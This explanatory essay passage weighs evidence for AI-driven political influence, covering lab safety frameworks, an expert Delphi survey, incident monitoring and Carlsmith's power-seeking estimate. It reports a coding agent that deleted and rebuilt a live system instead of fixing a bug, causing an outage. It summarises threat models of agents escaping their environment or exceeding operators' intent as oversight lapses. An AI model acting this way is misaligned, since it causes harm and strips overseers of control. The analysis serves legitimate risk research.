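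In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level, and it released the model. This result is weak evidence about smaller kinds of political influence, because a model could out-argue champion debaters, or change a ministry's position on one question, without causing harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. When a model triggers an early warning, the company may move the warning threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached the critical level, it can consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and labels the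 manipulation level "exploratory". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the limited external accountability.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, objects that persuasion had disappeared even from the list of categories for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

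OpenAI has a reasonable case for its choice, because a laboratory test usually measures a few conversations, whereas an influence operation may use many accounts for months, which a company can observe only after release. But monitoring finds a campaign only once it has begun, and each company sees only its own products. Tracking a risk category can also lead a company to stop work before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold, amid concern about the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. The 2025 framework had no threshold for persuasion that could trigger a similar pause.

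OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the risks OpenAI must manage. It describes three tiers of capability for cyber-offence, for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. Other companies do assess manipulation before release. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside weapons and cybersecurity. A missing threshold therefore reflects a company's view of how to manage the risk and is not evidence of what its models can do.

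In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The reason was Astra's possible cyber capability, so persuasion will not necessarily return to the framework's list.

### Asking experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers over several rounds. This limits the influence of famous participants and clears up misunderstandings about the questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on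 the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

The category closest to political influence is "dangerous capabilities", which includes persuasion and political strategy. The average estimate for it was 21.5%, assuming that governments and organisations took no extra precautions. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not the chance that they are right. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

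The category also includes weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% comes from political abilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different harms in mind, and that the definitions of catastrophe may not be equally serious. For example, a single large hurricane can cost $100 billion, but the end of democracy would be far worse.

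The estimates are also difficult to add up. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

If the 18 categories mostly described the same few disasters, the chance could be much closer to that of a single risk. The survey is more useful for seeing which risks worry experts most than for estimating how soon any of them will happen.

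### Watching for real incidents

Analysts can also look at what AI systems do after release. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to detect AI systems operating outside human control. It draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 14 specialists, and develops two threat models. In one, an AI agent escapes from its environment and gathers resources by itself. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent goes beyond what its operators intended while they check its work less and less carefully.

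Bollinger and colleagues consider the institutional case more urgent because it requires only abilities that AI already has. It is also closer to political influence, since officials could come to approve an agent's recommendations without reading them.

Analysts conclude that such monitoring is partly feasible. Useful public evidence includes conversations that users share online and institutions' procurement and budget records. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used shared conversations to document hundreds of incidents of worrying behaviour. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The incident was not political, but an agent with similar permissions in a tax office might have caused a political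 crisis.

The most informative records are often in companies' private logs. Bollinger and colleagues also say that nobody has validated their method against a real loss of control, because no case had been confirmed when they wrote in June 2026. The Medicare breach happened five days before their paper's date and remained unknown outside OpenAI for almost three months, which suggests that outside observers can miss a lot.

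Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret. If N is the real number and r the share that somebody notices and reports, the count is

n = N × r

If 1,000 incidents happen every year but the share that observers notice rises from 5% to 15%, the count triples from 50 to 150 even though the machines have not changed. Counts of drone sightings in Europe in 2025 had the same problem.

### Turning the evidence into a probability

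None of these methods gives the probability that a machine, with or without help, will perform all seven functions. An example with invented numbers shows what an analyst would have to assume to calculate it. Suppose a machine has a 0.9 chance of moving and continuing to operate well enough for some political purpose, and a 0.7 chance of recognising what it needs to recognise. Together these give 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The other five functions are strategic, and the table compares three ways of supplying them.

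| Source of the five strategic functions | Chance of having all five | Chance of having all seven |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, with five independent abilities at 0.1 each | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 | about 0.000006 |
| One general AI system, with all five together at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| People, independently at 0.8 for each function | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | about 0.21 |

The machine's body and sensors are the same in every row. The general AI system has a chance 10,000 times higher than the machine with separate abilities because it needs only one success with a chance of 0.1, while the other machine needs five independent ones. A single system might well supply all five abilities because they overlap. A model that can predict how a minister will react could use that skill to choose an act, word a demand and adapt to the reply.

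People have a higher chance still because each function is much easier for them. They have to supply all five separately, but with a chance of 0.8 for each, the product is 0.33, compared with 0.1 for the general system. If one well-organised state could supply everything together with a chance of 0.8, the overall figure would rise to about 0.50.

Improving the machine matters much less. Perfect movement and recognition would raise the result in each row by a factor of about 1.6, because 0.63 would become 1. For the machine with separate abilities, the result would still be one in 100,000. A sharper camera or a longer flight is therefore weak evidence of political influence.

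A government worried about all three arrangements needs the chance that at least one works, not the product of the three results, because any one arrangement would be enough. That chance is at least 0.21, the largest of the three results, and at most 0.27, their sum. The exact value depends on how likely the arrangements are to succeed or fail together.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the problem with long chains

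The best-known calculation of this kind in AI safety is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In simplified form, his steps were:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Developers become able to build highly capable AI that plans and understands strategy, at a feasible cost | 65% |
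| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

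His calculation does not assume that the steps are independent. Each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened, and multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid. The first row of the invented example can be corrected in the same way. Suppose the machine has a 0.1 chance of being able to choose a politically important act. A machine that can do this must understand people fairly well, so it probably has some of the other abilities too. If the remaining four have conditional chances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is

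0.63 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.019

That is about 3,000 times the original figure, although the machine still has to supply everything itself.

Critics argue that people tend to reach answers that are too low with this method, even when they try to use conditional probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people do not adjust later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened. They are also reluctant to write 98% even when a step is nearly certain, and they forget other routes to the same result.

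The standard example is a political forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Giving him a 50% chance at each stage produced an estimate of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the stages were clearly related. If a candidate survives the first three, the usual reasons for expecting him to fail are probably weaker.

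Small errors also accumulate. If Carlsmith had set each of his six probabilities at 90% of its correct value, the product would be 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what it should be. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. An analyst could divide "persuade or state a demand" into writing a message, getting it to the right person and being believed. Three cautious guesses of 0.8 would then multiply to 0.51, even if the analyst would have given persuasion as a whole a 0.7.

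People can overestimate the probability of a series of events when they hear it as a story. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported on two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability of a break in relations between Washington and Moscow for any reason, and the other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario could not be more likely. The invasion made the break easier to imagine. Detailed accounts of robot coups could likewise lead readers to overestimate the chance of one.

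The criticism does not show that Carlsmith's 5% was too low, since some of his six numbers may have been too high. Splitting an estimate into steps is better for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a final figure. An analyst can also estimate the whole outcome directly and compare it with the product of the step probabilities. If one answer is 20% and the other 2%, at least one needs revising, and the individual steps are a good place to look for the error.

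### Common errors

Many estimates go wrong before the analyst multiplies anything, because they assume the machine must do everything itself. In the invented example, this assumption lowers the answer from 0.21 to 0.000006, a factor of about 33,000. The lower figure applies only to a machine that acts unaided.

The lack of a test doesn't show that an ability is absent, though some analysts treat it that way, and it doesn't prove danger either. Even a failed test can mislead, because the same model may do more with better tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Newer models can also overturn old results quickly, as Anthropic's robot dog experiments showed in less than a year. For an untested ability, a wide range, such as 0.02 to 0.3, is a more honest estimate than zero or a confident guess.

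The choice of cases can also distort an estimate. In a 1990 article, the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the claim that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. The claim looked convincing to people who studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, but the correlation largely disappeared when she included many slow-growing countries. Studies of drone incidents can go wrong in the same way. If 1,000 drones stray near airports and ten of them lead to new laws, someone who studies only those ten will find that every drone changed the law, when the real rate is 1%. Jones and Olken avoided this mistake by comparing assassinations with failed attempts. Drone studies should also include the flights that nobody reacted to, although these are much harder to find.

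Analysts can mistake a political effect for influence. For example, no-fly zones were widened after the Gatwick closure, but nobody has shown that a drone operator wanted this. To count a case as influence, an analyst should identify the actor, find evidence of what the actor wanted beforehand, and show that the government acted at least partly because of what the actor did. Inferring the actor's aim from the result is unreliable because almost any outcome suits somebody.

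### What should change an estimate

An observation is evidence for an ability if it is more likely when the machine has the ability than when it does not. The ratio of those two likelihoods, L, shows how far to move:

new odds = old odds × L

In the invented example, the general AI system had a 0.1 chance of having all five strategic abilities, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the system then does something that is five times as likely if it has all five as if it lacks at least one. The odds become 5 to 9, a chance of 0.36, and the result for all seven functions rises from 0.063 to about 0.22. Improving recognition from 0.7 to 0.9 instead would raise that result from 0.063 to only 0.081.

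| Observation | Machine acting alone | Machines with people |
|---|---|---|
| A drone flies further or recognises more kinds of object | Raise very slightly | Raise slightly |
| Another airport closes after sightings that nobody can confirm | No change | No change |
| An AI agent obtains money or access without permission and uses it to change a policy | Raise a lot | Raise |
| An AI system changes officials' minds for months, despite advisers who disagree | Raise | Raise |
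| A government meets a public demand, and its records show that drone attacks were the reason | No change | Raise |
| Newer models keep failing in thorough tests against human opponents | Lower | Little change |
| Investigators usually identify attackers, and governments refuse their demands | Lower slightly | Lower |

Tests against opponents deserve particular weight because laboratory tasks usually leave opponents out. In a convincing test, researchers would give one system a political aim, let it work for months against people trying to stop it, and record every kind of help it received. For ethical reasons, they would have to use a simulation or volunteers, so the results might not hold for real governments.

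Analysts should write down their predictions before the results arrive, so that they cannot adjust them afterwards. The Delphi experts have already done so. If 18 of their risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the expected number that do is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are related. If none of them does, the experts were probably too pessimistic. That conclusion would be weaker if the risks were closely related, or if governments had taken extra precautions that the estimates assumed they would not.
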